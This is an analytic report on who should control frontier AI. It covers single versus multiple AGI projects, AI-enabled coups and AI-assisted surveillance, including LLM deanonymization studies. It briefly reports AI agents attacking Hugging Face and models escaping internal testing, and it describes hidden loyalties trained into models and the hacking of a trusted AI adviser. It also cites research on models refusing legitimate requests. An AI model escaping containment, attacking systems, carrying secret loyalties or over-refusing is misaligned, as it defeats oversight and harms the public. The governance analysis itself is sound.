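The California case shows what the law can do against a private company. A government lab could have classified the whole matter. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued less than two months later. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

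Still, the suit came four months after the attack, and its financial penalties may be modest. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Officials can also be too lenient. Bonta's office had earlier made the deal that let OpenAI complete its change to a for-profit structure, and EyesOnOpenAI argues that the deal failed to protect the nonprofit's mission and its billions of dollars in charitable assets.

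Lawsuits and regulation also work only while the government is stronger than the company. That is a safe assumption about OpenAI today, but it would be much less safe if one company's models ran the government's computers and weapons, because officials would be relying on the company's own AI to enforce judgments against it.

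## The case for dividing control between states and companies

People who want to divide control of frontier AI think the danger comes from concentrated power, whoever has it. They accept much of the evidence against both governments and companies, and want each to be able to check the other. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) takes the idea from constitutional design, where the separation of powers and federalism split authority to prevent tyranny. It recommends keeping public, private and open-source AI in competition, so that neither the state nor the public depends entirely on companies, and giving independent overseers the power to subpoena developers.

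This view allows a large role for government, but it is equally hard to reconcile with a centralised project and with a company that has no rivals. Much of the argument is therefore about whether there should be one project or several.

### One project or several

Davidson and Hadshar, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine that choice in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They define centralising as merging all the projects or shutting down all but the leading one, either of which would need substantial help from the US government. They consider how centralising would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power.

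Rival developers have a reason to hurry and neglect safety, so a single project should reduce racing within the United States. Davidson and Hadshar think the reduction might be small, because teams inside one project could still compete and regulation could also slow separate companies. Competition may also improve safety if companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or have customers who want safer products and can recognise them.

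Centralising American AI development could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling computing power might lengthen the US lead, and a country with a long lead can pause when AI becomes dangerous without falling behind. But China might centralise its own research in response, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

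Davidson and Hadshar could not tell whether centralising development in a single project would make theft more or less likely overall. Such a project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. It might also employ more people than the labs it replaced. In a reply to readers, one of the two researchers imagined the government merging three labs of 100 employees each and expanding the merged project to 1,000 people, which would give a foreign spy more than three times as many people to try to recruit.

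They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, and they describe three ways it would do so. First, without rivals, the project would gather more resources, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Second, it could keep its best models for itself, leaving everyone else with worse access, whereas competing companies have to sell good models soon and cheaply. Third, it would merge more closely with the government. Several companies have to share the attention of one president and one set of officials, but a single project would have all of it, and the government and the developer would become less independent of each other.

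Davidson and Hadshar expect competition to be a stronger safeguard against all this than rules for a single project, such as a duty to let many companies sell its models. Their reason is that officials can reverse a policy, while a company with rivals has to sell its products to survive.

Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They call the essay a rough research note, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They list seven ways they could be wrong, including that only a single project might be secure enough and that regulation might fail to slow rival companies. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled how to weigh that risk against the risk of dictatorship. A reader who thought such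 a catastrophe much more likely could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a single project.

Davidson and Hadshar think designing the arrangement well matters more than choosing between one project and several. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly warns that a careless central project may damage national security more than the status quo does.

### Power without rivals

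Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, makes a moral case against a single dominant project. The title refers to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which is powerful enough to control the world and corrupts those who would use it. Cotton-Barratt thinks there is something wrong with gathering enough power to take over the world, even with good intentions, because everyone else abruptly loses control over their future. He compares living at the project's mercy to having a kind slave master, but considers it legitimate to gain influence by persuading people or selling them things.

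Cotton-Barratt also explains why power might corrupt. Most people have some selfish or harmful desires, and society rewards them for behaving well and punishes them for behaving badly. Since people can't hide their motives perfectly, becoming decent is often easier than pretending. Someone with enough power escapes this pressure, and people stop giving them bad news. Those willing to act unethically to get power are also more likely to end up with it. He believes the same applies to organisations, which would include government departments as well as companies.

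This is plausible, but more a theory than a finding. Cotton-Barratt says he formed it partly by thinking it through and partly by asking language models about well-known theories. The FBI's conduct under COINTELPRO fits it, since hardly anyone outside the bureau asked what its agents were doing. But one case cannot show that the lack of pressure caused that conduct.

Cotton-Barratt thinks having several projects, or "Three Rings", could remove quite a lot of the danger. They would compete to sell AI to everyone else, and their customers would then be strong enough to demand evidence that the models were not secretly loyal to their developers. If one project behaved badly, the others could punish it. But a few projects might collude. He is wary of a compromise in which one project trains the models and many companies adapt and sell them, because that project would still be a single point of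 control.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that investors around the world own the AI companies, that governments regulate them, and that the host government promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom compares ownership under different models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned by the US government would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 96% of the world's people would have none.

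Shareholders are a weak check on a government, though, and Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He points out that if there are several and one refuses to build something harmful, another may build it for the money. So although rivals make it harder for one company to dominate, they also make each company's refusal less effective.

### The costs of having several projects

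Cotton-Barratt's essay is deliberately one-sided, but he concedes that separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards. Critics of dividing control say that having several projects leads to more racing and theft, and more chances for one reckless developer to cause a disaster.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning the market. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab, but each lab counts only the part of the danger it adds that falls on itself. When three labs race, each accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers its measure of accumulated danger by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that binds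 every lab, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. A more informative result is that the probability would fall to 6% if a common rule set the pace that was best for the labs as a group.

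In Gan's model, a lab with no rivals has the same reason to slow down as three labs under a common rule, so merging the labs has no advantage over regulating them as long as somebody enforces the rule. Enforcement would be hard because each lab would gain by cheating. If only one lab slowed to the coordinated pace, it would achieve just 27% of the reduction in risk. The rule would also lengthen this period of development from 18 months to 69, and a government worried about China might refuse to wait that long.

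A reader of Davidson and Hadshar objected that rules this strict amount to centralisation, because one body decides who may train which models. One of the two writers answered that they use the word only for a single project that does all the initial training. The distinction matters for state misuse because a regulator that can forbid a training run has a great deal of power but does not automatically get to use the model.

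Other economic models support part of the worry about racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Merging firms, or adding a cautious public project, can help in some circumstances. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can also cause delay, because a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. A firm's position in the race may matter as well as the number of competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and found that those who fell behind took more risks.

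The hope that customers will reward safety has also lost some support. The reader who had objected to Davidson and Hadshar later noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the reader, had switched to these models because they were more capable. One author agreed that this counted slightly against competition, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better. That author had also become more worried about racing, and now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

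The reader illustrated the risk of theft with made-up numbers. Suppose a foreign government has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, it has to divide its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33%. Its chance of stealing at least one model is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21%. The 70% and 21% figures hold only if the three attempts are independent. If all three labs used the same security, a thief who failed against one would probably fail against the others too, and the chance of at least one theft would be lower than 70%.

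In 2024 one of the authors expected that the government could protect two to five projects at level 4, and perhaps level 5, on the research institute RAND's five-level security scale. Today's companies are well short of that. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, as Faisal (2026) relays in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Level 3 keeps out criminals but not skilled government hackers. This gap strengthens the case for government help with security, which does not require merging the companies.

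Merging AI projects into one would do less to prevent copying through ordinary use. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies have accused six Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A single project could prevent this by refusing to sell access, but that would concentrate power further.

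In the argument about reckless developers, each new AGI project is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems. If one bad ball can cause a catastrophe that the good ones cannot prevent, it is best to draw as few as possible. Accidents have already happened at more than one company. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic also escaped internal testing.

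A co-author replied that a single good project might save the rest. A responsible lab could solve alignment and share the solution, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. The reader doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable secrets. The co-author expected good projects to matter more than bad ones for now, but accepted that bad ones could matter more once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. If so, the case for having several projects weakens as AI improves.

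### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these risks trade off. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that officials in charge of a state project try to seize power, and a 40% chance that an attempt succeeds. The project also has a 1% risk of a catastrophic accident. Alternatively, suppose there are three companies, each with a 3% chance that its leaders try to seize power. An attempt has only a 10% chance of success, because the government and the two rival companies would oppose it. Racing between the companies raises the accident risk to 2%.

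| Arrangement | Risk of a successful power grab | Accident risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State project | 5% × 40% = 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Three companies | 3 × 3% × 10% = 0.9% | 2% | about 2.9% |
| State project with better checks | 5% × 20% = 1% | 1% | 2% |

The companies are very slightly safer than the original state project. If better checks halve the success rate of officials' attempts, the state project becomes clearly safer. The two arrangements are equal when 38% of officials' attempts succeed, so a small change in the strength of the checks reverses the ranking. Checks on companies matter too, since their total risk would rise to 3.8% if 20% of their attempts succeeded.

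The checks also have to last. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. If they did, the state project would return to 3% or worse.

The calculation understates the risk in a world with three companies because it leaves out officials, who could still try to seize power with models they had bought. If they tried as often as before but succeeded only 10% of the time, they would add 0.5 percentage points and bring the total to 3.4%, which is higher than the risk from the original state project. The case for dividing control therefore depends on companies being able to refuse a government as well as on their checking one another.

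In the totals, a power grab and an accident also count as equally bad. With the original numbers, anyone who considers an accident more than about 1.1 times as bad as a power grab should prefer the state project.

### The disputed points

The people who disagree about state control would put different numbers into this calculation, and some would add harms that it leaves out. Each of their main disputes affects the result:

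- If AI replaced the soldiers and officials a ruler depends on, attempts to seize power would succeed more often, and checks that rely on people refusing orders would fail.
- Surveillance and repression can do great harm without a coup, but the calculation counts only coups and accidents.
- The calculation leaves out war entirely, so it would understate the danger of a state project that made war more likely or more destructive.
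- Effective legal limits would make officials' attempts less likely to succeed. Their strength may differ between the US Constitution and the proportionality tests that courts apply in Europe and India.
- A secret project with good rules on paper may still belong in the 40% row if legislators, judges and inspectors cannot see whether officials follow them.
- If a company can't refuse a government and survive, three private companies may give officials almost as much power as a state project would, with the added danger of a race.

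## Whether AI frees rulers from needing other people's cooperation

Rulers depend on soldiers to use force, officials to enforce decisions, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check on rulers' power by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They cite the political scientist Milan Svolik to show that even dictators need support from groups such as the army.

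One example of officials refusing an order is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals helped turn the dismissal into a public scandal, and Nixon resigned the following August.

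Whether a soldier refuses depends heavily on what he expects other soldiers to do, Davidson told Filan, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid killing one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win, and plotters try to look as if they have already won. They may capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or gather the commanders and declare that everyone present has agreed, expecting no one to object. This helps explain how 60 troops could depose the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and how ten soldiers could carry out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

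Plotters who seize power still need the country to function. Davidson mentions another case, in Ghana, where discontent became so widespread that the military rulers handed power back to a more democratic government. If AI could do the work of people who refused to cooperate, a new regime would have less reason to give way.

### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if its builders openly make it obey one leader or small group ahead of the law or the institution it serves. A president, as commander-in-chief, could demand such loyalty from military AI.

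Davidson and colleagues describe how this could happen in an army without anyone planning a coup at the start. During a confrontation with a rival power, the armed forces rush to buy robots to replace soldiers. The president insists that the robots obey presidential orders, which sounds normal because today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgements to its human operators. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority. Later the president gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out. Davidson told Filan that such an army would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text would forbid it.

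Civil servants can delay an order, question it or leak it to a newspaper. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. AI systems loyal to a leader would remove both limits, so the leader could enforce neglected laws against opponents and ignore the same offences by supporters. Davidson and colleagues worry most about automating bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

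Singular loyalty could also begin inside an AI project. In one example, managers replace senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but the managers say these would reduce productivity. Building a hidden loyalty into the next model might not be illegal, so the system would do it if a manager asked. In a government project, public officials would give these instructions.

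### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to withhold dangerous capabilities from the public and eventually from most of their own staff. Senior people could exempt themselves from these limits, and a head of state could demand access on national security grounds. Once AI did most AI research, few human researchers would need to use the best models. A centralised project would narrow access further by removing the other developers.

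The people who kept access could ask the AI for political strategy, such as which allies to win over or which legal loopholes to exploit. They could use it to hack into military systems, which would be easier if the same AI had designed most of those systems and reused software across them. They could also use it to develop and manufacture weapons without human workers who might expose them. This would require much more advanced AI and robots than exist today.

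Davidson considers singular loyalty the more dangerous of the two conditions. He told Filan that a president with a loyal robot army would not need brilliant advice, because the strategy would be obvious. He was much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough, and thought it would most likely be used to get loyal systems into the army and government.

### Sudden and gradual takeovers

Plotters could stage a sudden coup with an automated army that was loyal to them, that they had hacked, or that they had secretly built. But Davidson and colleagues think AI could help with a coup even if human soldiers still did the fighting. Suppose most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters with exclusive access to the best hacking tools could break into it and use it to tell them that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's captured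 radio station, and the officers would hear the message from a source they trusted.

The gradual route is backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela and Hungary. Davidson imagines a president who has loyal military AI but tries to use as little force as possible. The president ignores some legal limits and uses drones to send protesters home. AI replaces officials who refuse to cooperate. Eventually everyone sees that nobody can stop the president.

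Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that the same might happen to a government that relies on taxes from AI companies.

These routes require very different levels of technology. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says existing AI could make backsliding considerably worse, for example by monitoring people and moderating what they post. Giving one person complete control would require AI that could replace almost everyone, including soldiers.

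### Ten commanders

An example with invented numbers shows how much automation could help a coup succeed. Suppose a coup succeeds only if ten commanders all comply, and each has a 70% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If machines that always obey replace eight of the commanders, only two people can still refuse, and the chance that both comply is 0.7², or 49%.

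Independence means that one commander's choice tells you nothing about the others'. Singh's account suggests that this is wrong, because commanders who are afraid of ending up on the losing side will copy one another. Suppose that half the time the coup looks likely to win and each commander has a 95% chance of complying, and half the time it looks likely to fail and each has a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, but the results change considerably:

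| How the commanders decide | Ten people | Two people and eight obedient machines |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3% | 49% |
| Influenced by who seems to be winning | 30% | 55% |
| All copying the first to decide | 70% | 70% |

A ruler gains less from replacing military commanders with AI the more those commanders copy one another, so automation would matter most in countries where officers decide independently. Where officers mostly side with whoever they expect to win, a plotter may gain more from controlling what they believe.

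The example also requires every commander to comply, which many real coups do not. Davidson pointed out in discussing secret loyalty that a small loyal force may be enough if everyone else does nothing.

### Direct command of the bureaucracy

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the US Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI could greatly increase a president's power without a coup. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has become increasingly sympathetic to this theory. Rozenshtein thinks the real limit on presidents' control has been practical, since no president can follow what nearly three million employees are doing. Civil servants can delay or misinterpret orders, and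 often they do not know what the president wants.

AI could help a president find out what officials are doing. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees offering them a way to resign, and its Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, a Meta model, to classify the replies. A later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, and the department used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein notes that a president could use the same methods to search all official messages for signs of disloyalty.

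The next step would be to train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and then use it to check every memo. The model could then produce a presidential "opinion" on a wetlands permit or an organic food label, even if the president had never thought about either.

Rozenshtein also expects AI to let presidents do more with this control. Prosecutors and agencies currently have to choose which cases to pursue, and Congress set harsh penalties assuming that they would ignore minor offences. An AI system could flag everyone who had overstayed a visa and start proceedings against all of them. AI-enabled attacks could also give presidents a lasting reason to use emergency powers. More than 40 national emergencies were already in force when he spoke.

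He says all this is possible with current tools or those of the next few years, so his argument does not depend on robot soldiers. But his evidence is stronger for monitoring than for control. Sorting emails helps a president identify uncooperative officials, but they can still refuse, resign or go to court. This check on the president would weaken further if AI took over their jobs. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, considers AI agents that replace civil servants and soldiers and may perfectly obey the president and senior officials.

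The US government is adopting AI quickly. Its inventory of AI uses listed 3,611 across the executive branch in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The total doesn't show how many of these uses replace an official who might have refused an order.

Rozenshtein accepts a role for AI in government because it could make services faster and less biased. But he suggests that slow, independent-minded officials may help protect Americans from tyranny. They can also obstruct an elected president's lawful policies, so preserving this protection can weaken democratic control of government.

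### Davidson's estimate

Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years at about 10%, as a guess, compared with perhaps 2% from political trends alone, without AI. His reasons were that AI is improving quickly, the government shows little interest in regulating AI companies, and the country is struggling to restrain its president. The White House Accord might help a little with the companies if they keep their promises, but it does not restrain a president.

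He gave Filan the same 10%, without a time limit, and called it "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would develop extremely capable AI and that their leaders would want more power. He was less sure that an executive would go as far as building a secret loyalty into the AI, or that the plan would work. A 40% chance for each of these two steps gives 16%, which he treated as roughly 10%. He wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a president could also attempt a coup.

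The estimate therefore covers company leaders as well as heads of state, and the two steps Davidson described were mainly about companies. The estimate is a reason to worry about AI-enabled coups, but it cannot show that state control would make them more likely. Davidson did think that countries such as China and Russia were at very high risk because their leaders already have so much power.

He also expects the danger to pass if society handles it well. Once AI runs much of the government and army, it could make coups harder than they are today if it reliably obeys the law rather than a single leader.

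### Slow armies and unreliable machines

Armed forces may automate too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Davidson and colleagues expect them to be cautious, but think competition with rival countries will push them to hurry. A partly automated army would be less useful in a coup, because human soldiers could take back control. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that a limited drone force would probably be enough only if the plotters also had some source of legitimacy, such as a president who pressed the army not to intervene. Heads of state would therefore have an advantage over company executives in the early stages of military automation.

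AI might also make rulers less secure, and Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that it will do so in authoritarian states in the long run. Foreign attackers can hack these states' systems from a distance. Autocrats keep people obedient through fear of punishment, but nobody can imprison an AI agent or frighten it into confessing. A regime also can't count on an agent's loyalty to the party or the nation, because the agent can only simulate it. If AI puts many people out of work, the regime will have more discontented citizens to manage.

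Hacking is a serious problem for any ruler who depends on machines. Veitch's point about loyalty is weaker, because a ruler needs soldiers to obey, whatever they feel, and a machine that reliably follows orders would do that. Engineers could retrain or replace a machine that disobeyed, but one that only seemed obedient would be a harder problem.

When Filan raised a similar problem, Davidson replied that a president would be foolish to rely on military AI they knew was misaligned. But a president who wrongly believed the AI was loyal might still carry out the coup and then lose power to it, so misalignment protects the public only if rulers recognise it in time.

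An AI that is too obedient could also harm a ruler. Davidson agreed with his interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution that an extremely loyal AI might endorse whatever the dictator had just said. That would lead to worse decisions, but it would not necessarily make the dictator easier to remove.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that very capable AI could create a despotic state that watches and controls everyone, or strengthen private groups so much that the state loses its authority. If the second danger is greater, keeping AI away from governments could make matters worse.

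### Whether models refuse to help

Some current models refuse to help with repression. In March 2026, Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 authoritarian scenarios, with requests at six levels of difficulty. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many direct requests, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely refused. At the hardest level, Hall gave the models ordinary-looking programming tasks in software that was plainly part of an authoritarian project, and all five mostly complied. A ruler's staff would probably divide the work into tasks like these.

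The differences were even wider in a larger test of 20 models reported in Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*. Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on propaganda based on real influence campaigns linked to authoritarian governments. Most helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claims more harmful.

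A model would have to refuse very consistently to replace the check that people provide. Suppose the eight machines in the earlier example run copies of one model, so they all obey or all refuse. If there is a 10% chance that they obey, the coup has about a 5% chance of success (10% × 49%), compared with 3% when it depends on ten independent people. The model would need to refuse about 94% of the time to match the eight commanders it replaced. If those commanders were influenced by who seemed to be winning, the model would need to refuse only about 46% of the time.

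A plotter could also test copies of the model in advance to see whether they would cooperate. Sounding out human officers is far riskier, since any of them might report the plot.

Refusal is also useful only if models can tell legitimate authority from illegitimate authority. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they discussed the reasons against the rule, but they often refused anyway. Models that behaved this way after a coup might refuse to help the new ruler's opponents because the ruler had made resistance illegal.

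Finally, a ruler can choose a model that does not refuse. A government might remove a commercial model's safeguards from its own version, especially if it controlled the developer. It could also use a model whose weights anyone can download. As Rozenshtein points out, Meta could not have stopped the Department of Government Efficiency from using Llama on federal employees' emails, because the model was already freely available.

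## What AI adds to state surveillance and repression

Officials can misuse AI without attempting a coup, for example by using it to find critics of the government and intimidate or punish them. The US Army and the FBI did this in the 1960s with human agents and paper files, and police and intelligence agencies used computers for it long before language models existed. This section therefore examines what newer systems add.

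Surveillance leads to repression in five steps. Officials collect information, link records about the same person, draw inferences about that person, select targets and act against them. Language models change the middle three steps most.

### From collection to action

Governments already collect more data from cameras, phones, public offices and data brokers than their staff can read. Language models do little to increase the amount collected, but they make it worth keeping written material that nobody previously had time to read, such as transcripts, police reports and years of social media posts.

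Older software joined records by looking for something they shared, such as a name or telephone number. Just Security gives the example of FALCON-SA, a Palantir tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used to link people across government and commercial databases. Analysts first had to sort the information into categories. A language model can read a report or forum post without that sorting, and can match two texts by content and style even if neither contains a name.

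Older surveillance tools combined location, payment and browsing records to infer mostly behaviour, such as where people went each day and whom they met. Language models can also infer beliefs. Just Security cites studies in which models accurately guessed people's political views from writing that did not state them.

Investigators used to find targets by starting with a known suspect or a rule written in advance. With a language model, an analyst can start with an opinion and ask who holds it. Just Security's examples include asking who has "unAmerican" views and who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. This ability is probably more useful to a repressive government than faster record-matching, because it can reveal opponents officials had never heard of. It also requires far fewer analysts, so there are fewer people who might refuse or leak.

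AI has the least effect on the last step of repression, which is acting against the people identified as opponents. A language model can draft a warrant application or recommend refusing a visa, but police officers still have to make the arrest. Until machines can replace the officers, a government may be able to identify many more opponents than it can detain.

### Identifying anonymous writers

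Many people who criticise governments online do so under false names. Identifying them used to take a skilled investigator hours, so it was worth doing only for important targets.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were already known because they had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web links and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for the person. It correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. In almost all the other cases it declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

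These users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide. The researchers accept that their methods would probably identify a smaller share of people who are trying to stay anonymous.

In another experiment, researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A government might do something similar to check whether a known person also writes anonymously. For each profile, software shortlisted the 100 most similar accounts, then language models chose one and rated their confidence in the match. With a confidence threshold strict enough for 99% of the matches to be right, the system found 45% of the people. An older method, adapted from one used to identify Netflix customers by their film ratings, found 0.1%.

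Having more accounts to search protects people only a little. When the researchers required 90% of matches to be right, the system found 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. They estimate that it would find about 27% among 100 million, although this extrapolates far beyond their data. People are better protected if they write less. In a test on Reddit film forums, the system matched only 3% of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common, but 48% of those with ten or more.

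AI's gain over older methods is much smaller when the data are already in neat tables. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents identified 79% of people in a sparse version of the Netflix ratings, compared with 56% for a traditional method. The agents also sometimes linked records to real people without being asked to identify anyone.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how well 15 set-ups of recent models could identify people from 822 invented interviews. Wen and Li based the interviews on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they could check every answer. The five best set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people, taking an average of 41 seconds to just over four minutes per interview. Three models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

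Wen and Li also tested ways of protecting people from being identified. They used standard software to mask names and places in 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the person. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. Telling the models not to identify anyone worked better, reducing average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search.

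Two of the five best set-ups used freely downloadable models, which a government could run without this safeguard. State control of a frontier developer would therefore add less to this kind of surveillance than it might seem, and a developer's refusal to help would prevent less of it. Identification should also be easier for governments, because they hold tax, travel and telephone records that the researchers did not have.

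### False alarms

Even an accurate system makes many mistakes when it searches a whole population for a few people. Suppose a government wants to find 3,300 people who are planning violence in a country of 330 million. Its system catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 3,267 planners but also flags about 330,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the system would have to wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 innocent people.

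Language models could make it affordable to check every flag a second time. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per person for a different task, and at that rate, checking all 333,000 people would cost about $330,000 to $1.3 million. But a second check of the same records may repeat the first one's mistakes.

An agency can also reduce false alarms by acting only when the system is confident. In Wen and Li's test, only 18% to 45% of the names suggested by the six strongest set-ups were right, depending on the model. Among the names that the models marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were right. This caution also means missing more real targets. When only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, Lermen and colleagues could keep 90% of their matches correct, but they found only about 9% of the accounts that had a match.

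A repressive government may not think this caution is worthwhile. The innocent people it flags can't easily sue it or vote it out, and a police visit to the wrong person still frightens the neighbours. Its targets may also be far more common than violent plotters, in which case most flags will be correct. The table uses the same error rates and changes only the number of people the government is looking for.

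| People the government is looking for | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 (1 in 100,000) | 3,267 | about 330,000 | 1% |
| 330,000 (1 in 1,000) | 326,700 | about 330,000 | 50% |
| 33 million (1 in 10) | 32.7 million | 297,000 | 99% |

A system that is nearly useless for finding terrorists could therefore be very good at listing people who dislike the president. Real systems may judge opinions less accurately than this, but the pattern holds at any fixed error rate.

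False alarms do hurt a repressive government. They waste officers' time, and people who expect to be punished whatever they do have less reason to keep quiet. Democratic agencies may tolerate more false alarms than they should. Just Security notes that analysts may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. Analysts may also trust the software too much. In one study Just Security cites, five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%.

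### Facial recognition and protest in China

The experiments on anonymous writers show what models can do, but not whether surveillance reduces opposition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines that question for facial recognition in China during the 2010s, before governments had useful language models. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats with records of what local police forces bought.

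Police in China bought more facial recognition technology after local unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a growing local economy, might have caused both increases. A second analysis therefore used only the unrest predicted by local weather and by protests elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but gives police no obvious reason to buy cameras. This analysis produced a larger estimate, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

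The study then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that usually led to more unrest had about a quarter less effect in areas where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition. A similar increase in both facial recognition and surveillance cameras cut the effect by half. Facial recognition bought by public bodies other than the police made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local government. Still, police forces did not buy the technology at random, and the one-quarter estimate is statistically weak in two of the four versions of the analysis.

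Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Suppliers that won a police contract after unrest had produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses. The government's efforts to control protest thus helped build the country's AI industry.

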